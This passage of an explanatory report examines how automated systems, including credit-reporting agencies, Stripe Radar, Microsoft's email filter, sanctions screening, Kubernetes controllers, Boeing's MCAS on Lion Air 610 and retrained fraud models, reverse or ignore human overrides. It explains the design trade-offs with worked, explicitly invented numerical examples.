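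The Equifax order turns the vague duty into specific tasks. Equifax must write matching rules that find "likely identical accounts" from the same or a different furnisher, and submit the rules to the CFPB's supervision director within 90 days. It must keep a single record of each dispute for three years, including any changes to the consumer's file. Before staff dismiss a new dispute as frivolous, they must review any disputes about the same item from the previous 90 days, and a field in the system must show whether an earlier dispute led to a deletion or change.

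Those requirements address most of the faults the CFPB found, but the time limits may be too short. Most negative information can stay on a US credit report for about seven years, and a bank might sell an old debt four years after Equifax deleted it. By then Equifax could have discarded the dispute record. The suppressed item might still stop the debt from reappearing, but the order does not specify how long Equifax must keep that item.

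### The European duty to tell recipients

Article 16 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people require an organisation to correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay. Article 19 requires the organisation to report the correction to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the organisation must also tell them who those recipients are.

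In the United States, an agency notifies past recipients of a report only if the consumer asks and names them. The U.S. Code limits these notices to companies that received the report within the previous six months, or two years if it was for employment purposes.

The European rule would help Elena most if she took her complaint to the bank. The bank would have to correct its own accounts and tell the credit reporting agency, as well as any debt buyer that already had her data. Later files would then be correct, so the agency wouldn't need to recognize and block the old debt.

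If she complained only to the agency, Article 19 would help much less. The agency would have to inform the lenders that had received her report, but it would have to inform the bank that supplied the error only if that bank had also received the report. Otherwise, the bank might keep sending the same data. US law is stronger here because the agency must always tell the furnisher about a deletion or change.

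Neither GDPR article has an equivalent of the American certificate or the five-day notice. They do not specify what should happen if the old result comes back, and neither does the EU AI Act's provision on overriding a system's output. The GDPR's general accuracy principle requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate. An agency that repeatedly restored a deleted debt would struggle to meet that requirement, but the person would first have to discover the reinsertion.

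### The Experian lawsuit and enforcement since 2025

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, ten days before it issued the Equifax order. Experian is contesting the case, so the claims about its matching are still allegations. The CFPB also alleges that between February 2019 and February 2020 Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed tradelines without completing an investigation within 30 days, then processed the disputes late and reinserted some of them. Experian had not judged the debts false when it deleted them, and some of the reinserted debts may have been genuine, but the consumers had reason to think the matter was closed.

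The parties spent much of the first year arguing over whether the CFPB had sued too late. The court dismissed some claims and allowed the CFPB to amend them. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the second amended complaint of August 2025 alleges that Experian's failure to match debts from new furnishers is an unfair practice in itself. In October 2025 the court refused to dismiss that complaint. The page lists discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, as ongoing and records no ruling on whether Experian's matching broke the law. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Calendar for Honorable Douglas F. McCormick, Magistrate Judge* (2026) lists a May 2026 hearing on each side's request that the court order the other to hand over documents.

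The lawsuit is an exception to the CFPB's broad retreat under the Trump administration. The law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) counted six other credit reporting cases that the CFPB had dropped. In November 2025 the CFPB (2025) also ended an order against TransUnion over its handling of security freezes, and waived any alleged failure to comply with it. The order was supposed to last five years but ended almost three years early, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*. Common Dreams' *Report Outlines How Trump CFPB Gave 'Corporate Pardons' to Companies* (2026) reported a *Guardian* analysis that found the administration had almost entirely abandoned consumer protection lawsuits while complaints surged.

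The CFPB's page on the Equifax order, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, mentions no early termination. But the order relies heavily on CFPB staff, who have to review the matching rules and read Equifax's annual compliance reports. Equifax submits both to the CFPB rather than publishing them, so outsiders can't readily check whether the rules would now catch a debt like Elena's.

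Consumers can still sue the agencies themselves. Federal consumer protection litigation reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting cases, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. But a consumer has to notice the problem before suing, and the public now has less information about whether others share it. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reported that in August 2026 the CFPB announced it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints. Those accounts were one of the few places where outsiders could have read that a deleted debt had come back.

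## Fraud and threat filters that flag cleared cases again

Unlike a credit reporting agency, which restores an error when a furnisher sends it again, a fraud filter can repeat a mistake without any new file because it checks each payment anew. If it ignores an employee's decision to clear a customer, it will probably block the customer's next payment for the same reason it blocked the last one.

### One card payment, blocked twice

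Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and screens them with a fraud filter called Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar's models give each payment a risk score from 0 to 99, based on hundreds of factors and on data from other businesses that use Stripe. By default, Radar allows payments that score 65 to 74, which it classes as elevated risk, and blocks those that score 75 or more, which it classes as high risk.

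Suppose a camera shop uses Radar, and a regular customer called Tomas orders a $900 lens while travelling.

1. Radar gives the payment a score of 82, because the amount is large and Tomas is in a country where he has never used the card.
2. The rule against high-risk payments applies, and Stripe rejects the payment without sending it to the card network.
3. Tomas writes to the shop and confirms that he placed the order.
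4. An analyst at the shop looks at his earlier purchases, decides that he is genuine, writes "customer verified" in the case file and asks him to pay again.
5. Tomas pays again from the same hotel. Radar calculates roughly the same score and blocks him.

The analyst's override went into a file that Radar doesn't read. The second attempt had the same card, amount and location, so Radar gave it the same score.

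Trying again can expose Tomas to a second kind of block. Shops can write their own rules for Radar, and Stripe's *Rules reference* says those rules can use the number of times a customer has tried to pay in the past hour. If the shop blocks anyone who makes several attempts in an hour, each retry brings him closer to that limit.

To make the decision last, the analyst should have clicked "Add to allow list" on the blocked payment. Stripe does not then retry the payment, but Radar stops blocking later attempts with the same payment method or email address. The model might also learn from the analysts' decisions, but not soon enough to help Tomas today.

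### Why the same customers keep getting flagged

A filter with a low error rate can still be wrong about the same people again and again. Suppose 2% of a shop's honest customers have habits that look like fraud, such as frequent travel, and the filter wrongly blocks 40% of their payments. It wrongly blocks only 0.2% of everyone else's. If all customers buy equally often, the overall rate of false alarms is

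0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 1%

About 80% of those false alarms (0.008 out of 0.00996) fall on the small group that looks suspicious. A customer who has just had one false alarm therefore has about a 32% chance of another on the next payment:

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.002 ≈ 32%

These figures are invented, but the pattern will appear wherever features of the customer, rather than of a single payment, caused the first alarm. A shop that only counts its false alarms will see a rate of 1%. To find the 32%, it has to link each alert to the same person's earlier clearances, which it can't do if those are free-text notes.

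Scoring people less often can reduce repeat alarms. Stripe Radar's fraud models score only the first payment of a subscription run through Stripe's billing product. Radar still checks every renewal against the business's rules, so a renewal can fail, but not because of a new score.

### Which rule wins

Radar applies its rules in a fixed order, starting with those that ask the card issuer for extra authentication, followed by allow rules, block rules, and rules that accept a payment but send it to a person for review. When a payment matches an allow rule, Radar skips the block and review rules, even if the payment has a high risk score or matches a block list.

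Stripe illustrates this with a shop that allows US payments of normal risk and blocks payments above $1,000. A normal-risk US payment of $1,500 matches both rules and goes through. If the shop also allows everything under $10, even a high-risk payment of $9 goes through. The card issuer decides separately and can still decline either payment, so Tomas could get past the shop's filter and then have to persuade his bank.

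This order protects a clearance even from newer evidence. Suppose someone steals Tomas's card details a week after the analyst adds the card to the allow list. The shop discovers the fraud, refunds the payment and reports it to Stripe as fraudulent. Stripe's *Lists* explains that such a report adds the card and any associated email address to the shop's block lists. But under the published rule order, Radar would check the allow rule first and accept the thief's next purchase. To prevent that, the shop would also have to remove the old allow entry.

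The allow entry also has to match the next payment. Stripe identifies a card by a "fingerprint" that is unique to its number, so a replacement card with a new number has a different fingerprint. Shops can instead mark a customer as trusted in their own records and write a rule that allows payments from trusted customers. That rule fails if the shop's software leaves out the field that marks the customer as trusted, because Radar treats any comparison with a missing value as false. It also fails if one program writes "true" and another writes "True", because these fields are case-sensitive. In both cases Radar applies the score even though the analyst's decision is still on record.

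Entries on Stripe's default fingerprint allow lists last no more than 30 days. If a cleared customer buys something every six weeks, each entry will expire before the next order. The limit applies to fingerprints, so an entry for the customer's email address could last longer, and shops with the more advanced version of Radar can create their own fingerprint lists with no end date. Stripe shows who added each entry and when, so a later analyst at least knows whom to ask.

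### How Microsoft's email filter retires a clearance

A fixed 30-day limit applies whether or not the filter still makes the original mistake. Microsoft has a more elaborate rule for how long overrides last in the filter that checks its business customers' email for spam, phishing and malware. Administrators can override this filter by adding an *allow entry* for a sender, web address or file to the Tenant Allow/Block List.

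By default, Microsoft removes an allow entry 45 days after its "last used date". The filter updates that date only when it again classifies the sender as malicious and the entry overrides that verdict. Once the filter classifies the sender as clean, the date stops changing, so the entry eventually expires.

In *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, SehrishKhan (2024) gives the example of a sender that the filter stops misclassifying. A reader replied with the harder case of a sender who writes only occasionally.

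| Event | Sender in Microsoft's example | Occasional sender |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator adds the allow entry | 1 July | 1 July |
| Filter last classifies the sender as malicious | 29 July | 1 August |
| Microsoft removes the entry | 12 September | 15 September |
| What happens to later messages | The filter delivers them, because it has classified the sender as clean since 30 July | A message on 1 October may go to junk or quarantine, because the filter never changed its verdict |

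Under the rule, an allow entry expires after 45 days without use, on the assumption that the filter has corrected itself. A Microsoft employee gave this explanation in reply to a forum question about an alert, *system has learned from the submission / mail is automatically allowed* (underQualifried, 2025). But an entry can also go unused because the sender hasn't written. A supplier who invoices every three months could need a new allow entry each time.

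Microsoft alerts administrators when it removes an entry, so the expiry is not silent. For an occasional sender, though, the alert would come about two weeks before the blocked message, and an administrator who thought it meant the filter had learned to allow the sender would have no reason to act.

Even frequent senders can have their emails blocked again. In *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists* (2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, an administrator complained that every 45 days, staff stopped receiving emails from DocuSign, an electronic signature service. A volunteer moderator replied that the filter was supposed to learn during that period and suggested opening a support ticket. This single complaint is hard to reconcile with the rule, since regular emails that the filter still misclassified should have kept the entry from expiring. Perhaps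 the filter classified DocuSign's emails as clean for 45 days, then started flagging them again after Microsoft had removed the entry. The administrator may also have been using an entry with a fixed end date.

The current rule is still an improvement. Entries used to expire after about 30 days, and Microsoft acknowledged that the filter then blocked the same legitimate emails again. The company first extended entries 30 days at a time, up to 90 days after their creation, and later linked expiry to the last use.

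Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the current figure. *Allow or block URLs using the Tenant Allow/Block List* gives 45 days after the last use as the default, but an explanatory paragraph on the same page gives 30 days after the filter finds the item clean. The command for creating entries accepts only 45 for this option, according to *New-TenantAllowBlockListItems*. Administrators can instead choose one day, seven days or a date up to 30 days ahead. They can't make an ordinary sender's entry permanent, although entries for "spoofed" senders, where one system sends mail in another's name, never expire.

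### Verdicts that an administrator cannot simply override

The more dangerous the filter's verdict, the harder it is to override.

| Filter's verdict on a sender or web address | What the administrator can do |
|---|---|
| Bulk mail, spam or high-confidence spam | Add an allow entry directly |
| Phishing, but not high-confidence phishing | Add an allow entry directly |
| High-confidence phishing or malware | Submit the item to Microsoft, confirm that it is clean, and then allow it |

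Microsoft requires a submission for files, whatever the verdict. The submission makes an administrator look at the specific item again and lets Microsoft correct the filter for everyone.

A block entry also overrides an allow entry for the same item, the opposite of Stripe's order. If one administrator allows a supplier and another blocks it, the supplier's emails are blocked. This seems safer for email, because one malicious attachment can do more damage than a delayed invoice. But a careless block that somebody added months earlier and forgot can override a careful clearance.

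Each allow entry covers only one item, so if the filter blocked a message because of both its sender and a link, allowing the sender is not enough. Submitting the whole message solves this, because Microsoft then creates an entry for each item that caused the block.

Microsoft also matches allow entries more strictly than block entries. Blocking "contoso.com" blocks every page and subdomain of that site, but allowing "contoso.com" does not allow "www.contoso.com" or "contoso.com/a". An administrator who allows a supplier's home page may find that the filter still blocks a link to the supplier's invoices. If the administrator reports the blocked link to Microsoft as a mistake, the resulting entry covers variations of that link.

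### Known false matches in sanctions screening

Banks keep lists of cleared customers who are known false matches, and they rely less on fixed time limits for these entries. The Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019) calls these "Good Guys" lists. It tells banks to document their reasons for such rules and to have independent staff or outside experts test them.

Suppose an analyst clears a bank customer named Ana Petrova, born in 1984, because the sanctioned Anna Petrova was born in 1961. If the government later adds 1984 as a second possible birth year for the sanctioned woman, or the bank corrects its customer's date of birth, the analyst's reason may no longer hold and the software should raise a new alert.

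To avoid repeating an alert that an analyst has cleared, sanctions-screening software has to store more than "Ana Petrova: cleared". It also has to record which sanctions entry the analyst compared her with and what both records contained at the time. If it stores only her name, it may suppress an alert when she matches a different person added to the sanctions list later. If it reopens the case after every trivial edit, such as a new phone number, the analyst will have to clear her repeatedly.

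The rules can change too. OFAC published its guidance on false hit lists alongside a case against M&I Bank. Importing Iranian carpets was no longer legal after 29 September 2010, but the bank never updated its procedures, according to NAFCU, an association of American credit unions. *OFAC Issues False Hit List Guidance*, by the American law firm Dinsmore, adds that, according to OFAC, the bank left a customer on its false hit list and so processed prohibited transactions in 2011. Harris Bank became liable for them when M&I merged into it. Comparing the customer's name and birth date with the list every night would not have revealed the problem, because it was the law that had changed.

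### The security case for expiry

Reopening a case after a relevant change works well when the change appears in a record, but a card theft usually doesn't. The card number, name and allow entry stay the same, and the shop may not find out until the real owner complains. A thief can take over an account that an analyst correctly cleared last week, and the clearance would then help the thief get past the filter. Stripe gives this kind of abuse as its reason for the 30-day limit and warns that the risk grows when businesses don't remove unnecessary entries.

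Each card on the list adds risk because the filter will not stop it if thieves obtain it. Suppose a shop clears 100 new cards a month and never removes any. After three years, the list holds 3,600 cards. If thieves obtain one card in a thousand each month, they get 3.6 listed cards a month. If the shop instead removes each card after a month, the list holds about 100 cards, and thieves get one roughly every ten months.

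But when allow-list entries expire, the filter can go back to blocking legitimate customers. Suppose all 3,600 customers still buy once a month, and each has the earlier example's 32% chance of another false alarm. Without the allow list, the filter would wrongly block about 1,160 of them in a month to stop at most 3.6 stolen cards. That is worth it only if a stolen card does more than 320 times as much harm as a false block. A stolen card might well do that much harm at a jeweller's, but probably not at a shop that sells phone cases.

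Expiry looks better in this comparison if many of those customers never come back, since removing their entries does no harm. This favours a rule based on use. Microsoft's version would remove an entry after 45 days, so a shop would need to change it to keep entries for customers who buy every few months.

A shop can also limit what a clearance covers. Stripe's rules can combine conditions, so the camera shop could allow cards on its list only for payments under $1,000. Tomas would get his lens, but the risk score could still block a thief who tried to spend $5,000 with his card. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* recommends using allow rules sparingly, because they override Stripe's default rules as well as the shop's other rules.

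### A sanctions block that ended in a time-out

Automation can also release something it should have kept blocked. According to a 2020 OFAC enforcement notice, American Express issued a prepaid card to Gerhard Wisser, who had been on the US sanctions list since 2009. When Wisser applied through a bank outside the United States in March 2015, the screening software flagged a possible match and sent the bank several messages declining the application. The bank kept trying until the software timed out, and American Express's system then approved the application automatically.

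The software also sent the case to a compliance analyst, who wrongly concluded that the applicant was a different man and put him on the company's "Accept List". Over the next eight weeks, Wisser loaded about $17,655 onto the card and withdrew nearly all of it at cash machines in Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

Software had issued the original refusals, so the time-out did not undo a human decision. But it would also have overridden a person's refusal if the system had handled a new attempt in the same way. OFAC called the automatic approval a "critical shortcoming". A safer system would hold applications when the screening software fails, although honest applicants would then have to wait.

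A rule that reopens a clearance only when a record changes might not have caught the analyst's mistake, because the sanctions entry was already six years old and the analyst had misjudged the match. OFAC found a violation but imposed no fine, partly because American Express had reported the case itself and fixed the faults. OFAC's earlier guidance on false hit lists recommends periodic reviews, which give a second analyst a chance to find clearances that were wrong from the start.

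## Controllers that restore a preset state

A controller repeatedly compares the actual state of something with a desired state and removes any difference. If a person changes the actual state but not the desired one, the controller treats the change as an error and reverses it. The manual change itself triggers the reversal, without a new data file or the new payment that a fraud filter needs before it makes another decision.

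The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* explains control loops with the example of a thermostat. If someone sets it to 20°C and the room is at 17°C, the thermostat runs the heating until the room reaches 20°C. Opening a window to cool the room only makes the heating run longer. To get a cooler room, the person has to turn down the dial, which sets the desired state.

Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers, consists largely of such loops. Engineers call the process *reconciliation*. It never ends, because servers fail and settings change all the time.

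### Ten copies become three again

Suppose an online shop runs three copies of its checkout program on Kubernetes, and each copy can handle 100 requests a second. During a sale, 800 requests arrive every second, so an engineer raises the number of copies to 10.

Two control loops now respond. The first, part of Kubernetes, starts seven more copies because three are running and the live settings specify ten. The second is Argo CD, a tool that compares the live settings with configuration files in Git, which records every version of a file and who changed it. The configuration file still specifies three copies.

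According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, changes to the live settings do not trigger a synchronization by default. If an option called self-healing is on, Argo CD restores the value in the file after a delay, normally five seconds. If a new copy of the checkout program takes 30 seconds to start, Argo CD cancels the increase before any extra copy has handled a request.

The engineer may not realize what happened. Argo CD labels the program "OutOfSync" while the two values differ and "Synced" once they match again. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* explains that this label shows only whether the live state matches Git, and that a separate label shows whether the program is working. The checkout can therefore be "Synced" while failing most of its customers.

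Turning self-healing off only postpones the problem. Argo CD normally synchronizes once for each version of the files, so the ten copies stay up until someone changes the files. If a colleague corrects a typo in the same program's configuration two weeks later, Argo CD detects a new version, applies all of it, and sets the number of copies back to three. The colleague has no reason to suspect that correcting a typo reduced the number of checkout copies. When a program draws its configuration from several sources, a change in one source can also trigger a synchronization that overwrites a manual change to settings from another.

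The engineer has better options:

- **Change the file.** Argo CD looks for new versions every two to three minutes. At 500 failed requests a second, a three-minute wait costs the shop 90,000 requests, although the engineer can avoid it by starting a synchronization by hand. If a colleague has to approve the change first, that takes longer.
- **Switch off automatic synchronization.** The manual change then lasts until somebody switches it back on. But if the shop uses an ApplicationSet, which manages many programs from one template, switching it off for a single program has no effect. The engineer has to know about the template and change the setting there.
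- **Let an autoscaler set the number.** This is another controller, which adds copies when the load rises and removes them when it falls.

Argo CD blocks rollbacks to an earlier version of a program while automatic synchronization is on, rather than accepting them and silently undoing them. This is inconvenient in an emergency, but the engineer learns immediately that the rollback has not worked.

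### Why engineers want automatic restoration

The loop that undoes the engineer's change also repairs failures. If a server breaks down and one of the three copies is lost, Kubernetes starts a replacement without human intervention. It would do the same if an engineer had deleted that copy on purpose, since either way the loop detects two copies instead of three.

Self-healing extends this protection to settings. If an intruder gained access to the live system and replaced the checkout program with a version that copies card numbers, Argo CD would restore the genuine version within seconds. But if the intruder could also change the files in Git, Argo CD would install the malicious version itself.

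A more ordinary reason to reverse manual changes automatically is that people forget about them. An engineer might turn on detailed logging to find a fault and forget to turn it off, so the program would keep writing customers' addresses to a log. After a few years of such changes, nobody could rebuild the system from its files. With self-healing on, the only way to make a change last is to put it in Git, where colleagues can see who made it and when.

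Restoring a preset state assumes that the file is right and the live change is wrong. Restoration conflicts with a legitimate override when someone has the authority to change the live state but cannot update the file before the controller acts again. The engineer had that authority and could have changed the file, but not within five seconds.

Argo CD disables self-healing by default, as well as the automatic deletion of anything removed from the files. A team that enables self-healing everywhere gives up some of this protection and probably needs an emergency procedure for pausing it.

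### How Kubernetes records who manages a field

The engineer also needs a way to detect conflicts. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) describes a Kubernetes object as shared state, because people, deployment tools and controllers can all write to it. Under the older method, *client-side apply*, a tool could not detect whether its next write would erase someone else's change. Under the newer method, *server-side apply*, Kubernetes checks for this before applying the write.

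Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* sets out the rules. Each field in an object, such as the number of copies, has one or more *managers*. A manager is a person's tool or an automated program that relies on the field keeping its value. In the checkout example, the process would work like this:

1. A deployment tool applies the file, which asks for three copies. Kubernetes records the tool as the manager of that field.
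2. The engineer changes the number to ten with an ordinary command. Kubernetes accepts the change and records the engineer's program as the new manager.
3. The deployment tool applies the file again. Kubernetes finds that the request would change a field with a different manager, so it rejects the request and reports a conflict.
4. The deployment tool, or the person running it, chooses one of three responses.

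| Response | Copies afterwards | Manager afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Force the write | 3 | The deployment tool |
| Give way by leaving the field out of the request | 10 | The engineer's program |
| Share the field by changing the request to ten | 10 | Both |

Sharing protects the value from both sides. If either manager later applies a different number, Kubernetes reports a conflict again.

The check works field by field, unlike a version check on a whole document, so a tool that leaves the number of copies alone can still update everything else. Kubernetes (2022) describes a deployment tool, Kluctl, that does this. When Kluctl receives a conflict, it reads which fields are in dispute and who manages them, then decides for each field whether to force the write. It warns the user when it doesn't. The engineer's ten copies could survive, and whoever ran Kluctl would know that the file was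 out of date.

Handing a field over to an autoscaler takes more care. An engineer can delete the line that sets three copies so that the file doesn't conflict with the autoscaler. If the autoscaler has not yet written its own number, though, the field has no manager, and Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy. The simple solution is to leave the line in until a conflict shows that the autoscaler has taken over. To delete the line sooner, the engineer can first apply the number three under a temporary manager name, which Kubernetes removes once the autoscaler changes the number.

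### What field ownership does not protect

Only server-side apply can fail because of a conflict. An ordinary update changes the value and takes over the field, whoever managed it before. The engineer used an ordinary update to set the number of copies to ten, and a tool can use another to set it back to three.

Controllers that do use server-side apply can still force their writes, and the Kubernetes documentation strongly recommends that they always do this on objects they own and manage, because a controller may be unable to resolve a conflict and could get stuck with no person watching. As a result, manual changes have the least protection against the programs most likely to undo them.

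Strimzi, which runs the messaging software Apache Kafka on Kubernetes, uses a controller that first tries to write without force (Strimzi, 2026). If it meets a conflict, it logs the error, forces the write, and adds a log entry about the overwritten change. An engineer who reads the log can work out why a setting changed back. However, nobody can object beforehand, and the log entry is unlikely to alert someone who doesn't know to look for it.

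The opposite problem arises when a manager never releases a field. If the deployment tool always leaves the engineer's change in place, and the engineer forgets to reduce the ten copies after the sale, the shop keeps paying for seven copies it doesn't need. Kubernetes records the manager's name, the type of operation and the time of the change, but not the reason for it or when it should end. The deployment tool therefore can't distinguish a temporary measure for an emergency that ended last month from a permanent decision.

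The manager name that Kubernetes records for a change may not identify the person who made it. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, uses the manager name "kubectl" by default for server-side apply. If two engineers both apply changes this way, Kubernetes records the same manager for both, so the second can overwrite the first without Kubernetes reporting a conflict. To prevent this, they would have to choose separate manager names.

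Any program with permission to update an object can erase its ownership records, and Kubernetes does not track ownership correctly for some parts of objects. An upgrade can also remove protection. If the developers of a custom object type split a block of settings that had a single manager into separately managed fields, Kubernetes cannot determine who should own each field, so another program can change them without causing a conflict.

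### The automatic trim on Lion Air flight 610

Unlike the engineer, who could have changed the file, the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX could not correct the faulty reading that was driving its automation. Their attempts to counteract the automation kept restarting it.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 11 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight second by second.

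The automation was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was meant to act when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became unusually high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It was active only when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted.

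MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors. On flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the other, probably because a repair company had miscalibrated it. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not close to stalling.

Pilots can move the same stabilizer with switches on the control wheel, which is called *trimming*. Pressing a switch stopped MCAS and could reverse its effect. But when the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset, and if the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later, it pushed the nose down again. This is an extract from the flight recorder data:

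| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:25:40 | MCAS trims the nose down for 6 seconds |
| 23:25:46 | The captain trims it up for 7 seconds, then for 1 more |
| 23:26:00 | MCAS trims it down for about 7 seconds |
| 23:26:06 | The captain trims it up for 6 seconds |
| 23:26:17 | MCAS trims it down for about 4 seconds |
| 23:26:20 | The captain trims it up for 4 seconds |
| 23:26:29 | MCAS trims it down again |

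In each of these cycles, MCAS started again about five seconds after the captain finished a nose-up input. In the roughly six and a half minutes between the final flap retraction and the end of the recording, the recorder captured at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots.

The aircraft stayed under control for as long as the captain's corrections roughly matched what MCAS had done. If MCAS lowers the trim by *d* units in an average cycle and the pilot restores *u* units, then after *n* cycles a starting trim of *T* becomes

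*T* − *n*(*d* − *u*)

The captain applied about as much nose-up trim as MCAS applied nose-down, and the trim generally returned to 5 units or more. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer made shorter corrections, some lasting only a second. Over the next four MCAS activations, the trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, an average net loss of about 1.3 units per activation. The first officer also pulled on the control column, eventually with a force of 103 pounds (about 46 kg), but by then that was no longer enough to hold the nose up.

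### Why the pilots' corrections did not last

Using the trim switches overrode MCAS but also reset it, so it could activate again. KNKT identified three ways the crew could have recovered: trimming the aircraft fully each time, cutting power to the stabilizer motor, or no longer using the trim switches, so that MCAS would not reset. A crew that did not know about MCAS was unlikely to think of the last one.

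Boeing's designers expected pilots to trim the aircraft fully after each MCAS activation. For that reason, the company's engineers and test pilots, who discussed repeated activations during development, judged them no worse than a single one. Boeing's simulator tests covered MCAS commands of up to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, but the final design allowed 2.5 degrees at low speed. According to KNKT, two such commands without any correction would have been enough to reach the maximum nose-down position.

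Boeing had weakened another override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabilizer from moving the nose down. MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this override whenever MCAS was active.

The crew got no message that MCAS had activated, and neither the manuals nor their training mentioned the system. The trim wheels beside the pilots' seats turned each time it activated, but a stall warning was noisily shaking the captain's control column for most of the flight and may have drowned out the sound. An alert should also have warned the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but a software error made it work only with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

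Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. After 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they cut power to the stabilizer motor with two switches in the cockpit. When they restored power, the automatic commands moved the stabilizer again until the crew cut the power a second time. They flew the rest of the way to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel.

That override worked, but the switches were back in their normal position after landing. The captain reported that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, but did not mention the runaway stabilizer or using the switches. KNKT noted that an engineer who found the switches still in the cutout position would have had another clue to the fault. The next morning's crew took off with MCAS enabled and no record that the previous crew had needed to disable it.

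### How the redesign limited repeated activation

The first official response relied on the pilots. In December 2018, the US Department of Transportation published a directive requiring airlines to update the flight manual with instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer. In March 2019, a 737 MAX with a similar sensor fault crashed in Ethiopia.

When regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, they required changes to the automation. An FAA review listed the repeated commands as a safety issue separate from the reliance on one sensor. According to the review, pressing and releasing the trim switch for any length of time had been enough to restart the cycle. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the new software.

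| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two |
| If the sensors disagree | MCAS could still act on the faulty one | MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, and the cockpit shows a warning |
| Repeated activation | Possible five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | One activation for each high-angle event |
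| Strength | Repeated commands could overpower the control column | The pilot can always control the pitch with the column alone |

Aviation Today (2020) quoted the FAA confirming that pilots could no longer reset MCAS using the trim switches. With this change, the captain of flight 610 would have had to correct the trim once instead of more than 20 times, even if both sensors had been wrong in the same way.

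Several commenters on the proposed directive wanted MCAS removed from the aircraft. Others, including families of people who died in the Ethiopian crash, had fundamental concerns about its design and availability. The FAA kept MCAS because US rules require the control column to become harder to pull as the angle of attack rises, and MCAS provides that extra resistance. But the FAA found that the aircraft could still fly and land safely without it, so it was acceptable for MCAS to switch itself off when its sensors disagreed.

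The limit of one activation resembles ClueBot NG's practice of reverting an editor once and leaving the rest to people, and it has a similar drawback. If the angle of attack really is too high and the pilot trims against MCAS by mistake, MCAS will not activate again during that event. The pilot would have to lower the nose by pushing the column forward, which the FAA's tests showed was possible.

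## Retraining that loses or reverses a correction

Controllers restore a value that somebody set, such as the number of copies of a program to run. A machine-learning model has no such setting for each case. It derives its answers from past examples, and its developers regularly *retrain* it, producing a new version from newer data. Retraining could make a correction permanent by teaching the new version not to repeat the mistake, but the correction can get lost before training starts, and even if one version learns it, the next may not.

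### From an analyst's decision to the next model

Suppose the camera shop that blocked Tomas trains its own fraud model every month, and an analyst clears his payment in January. To influence the next model, that decision has to become a *label*, the answer attached to a training example. It can fail to do so, or fail to matter, in four ways:

1. Nobody exports it. The analyst records the clearance in a case file, but the training program reads the payments database, which still lists the payment as blocked. The program treats blocked payments as fraud.
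2. Other labels outvote it. The training data include the clearance, along with many similar payments that software has labelled "fraud".
3. The training program leaves it out. Because fraud is rare, developers often train on every fraudulent payment but only a sample of the genuine ones. If they keep 10% of the genuine payments, Tomas's has a 90% chance of being dropped. If they also use only the last 90 days of data, his payment is eligible for about three monthly retrainings. With a fresh sample each time, the chance that any of the three includes it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.
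4. The new model changes its answer anyway, even though the previous version had learned the correction.

In all four cases, Tomas's next block looks like an ordinary prediction. The training program doesn't check its results against past overrides, so it doesn't report the conflict.

Automatic labels outnumber human ones partly because a shop that blocks a payment may never learn whether the customer was genuine. The card's owner eventually complains about a fraudulent payment that goes through, but nobody complains to the bank about a blocked one. Unless an analyst investigates the blocked payment, the only label available is the old model's classification.

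### One human label against 199 automatic ones

Suppose the training data contain 200 payments that the model can't tell apart. Software has labelled 199 of them "fraud", and an analyst has labelled one "not fraud". The model does best in training by predicting the average of their labels, so it gives each payment a fraud probability of 199/200, or 99.5%, and Tomas stays blocked.

The developers could count the analyst's label more heavily. If it has weight *w* and each automatic label has weight 1, the predicted probability of fraud is

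199 / (199 + *w*)

At *w* = 20, the probability of fraud is still 91%. It falls to 50% at *w* = 199, so a shop that blocks payments with a probability above 50% needs a weight of at least 199 to reverse the decision. A shop that blocks only payments above 75% needs a weight of about 67.

Such weights make a wrong override dangerous. Suppose a thief had answered the shop's email and convinced the analyst that the order was genuine. With a weight of 200, that one mistake would make the model accept all 200 payments. If each was a fraudulent payment for a $900 lens, the shop would lose $180,000.

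It is safer to find out where the 199 labels came from. Perhaps 190 are unchecked predictions from the old model, and nine are frauds that cardholders confirmed. The developers could drop the 190 predictions because they add no independent evidence. That would leave nine frauds and one genuine payment, and the model would still predict 90% fraud.

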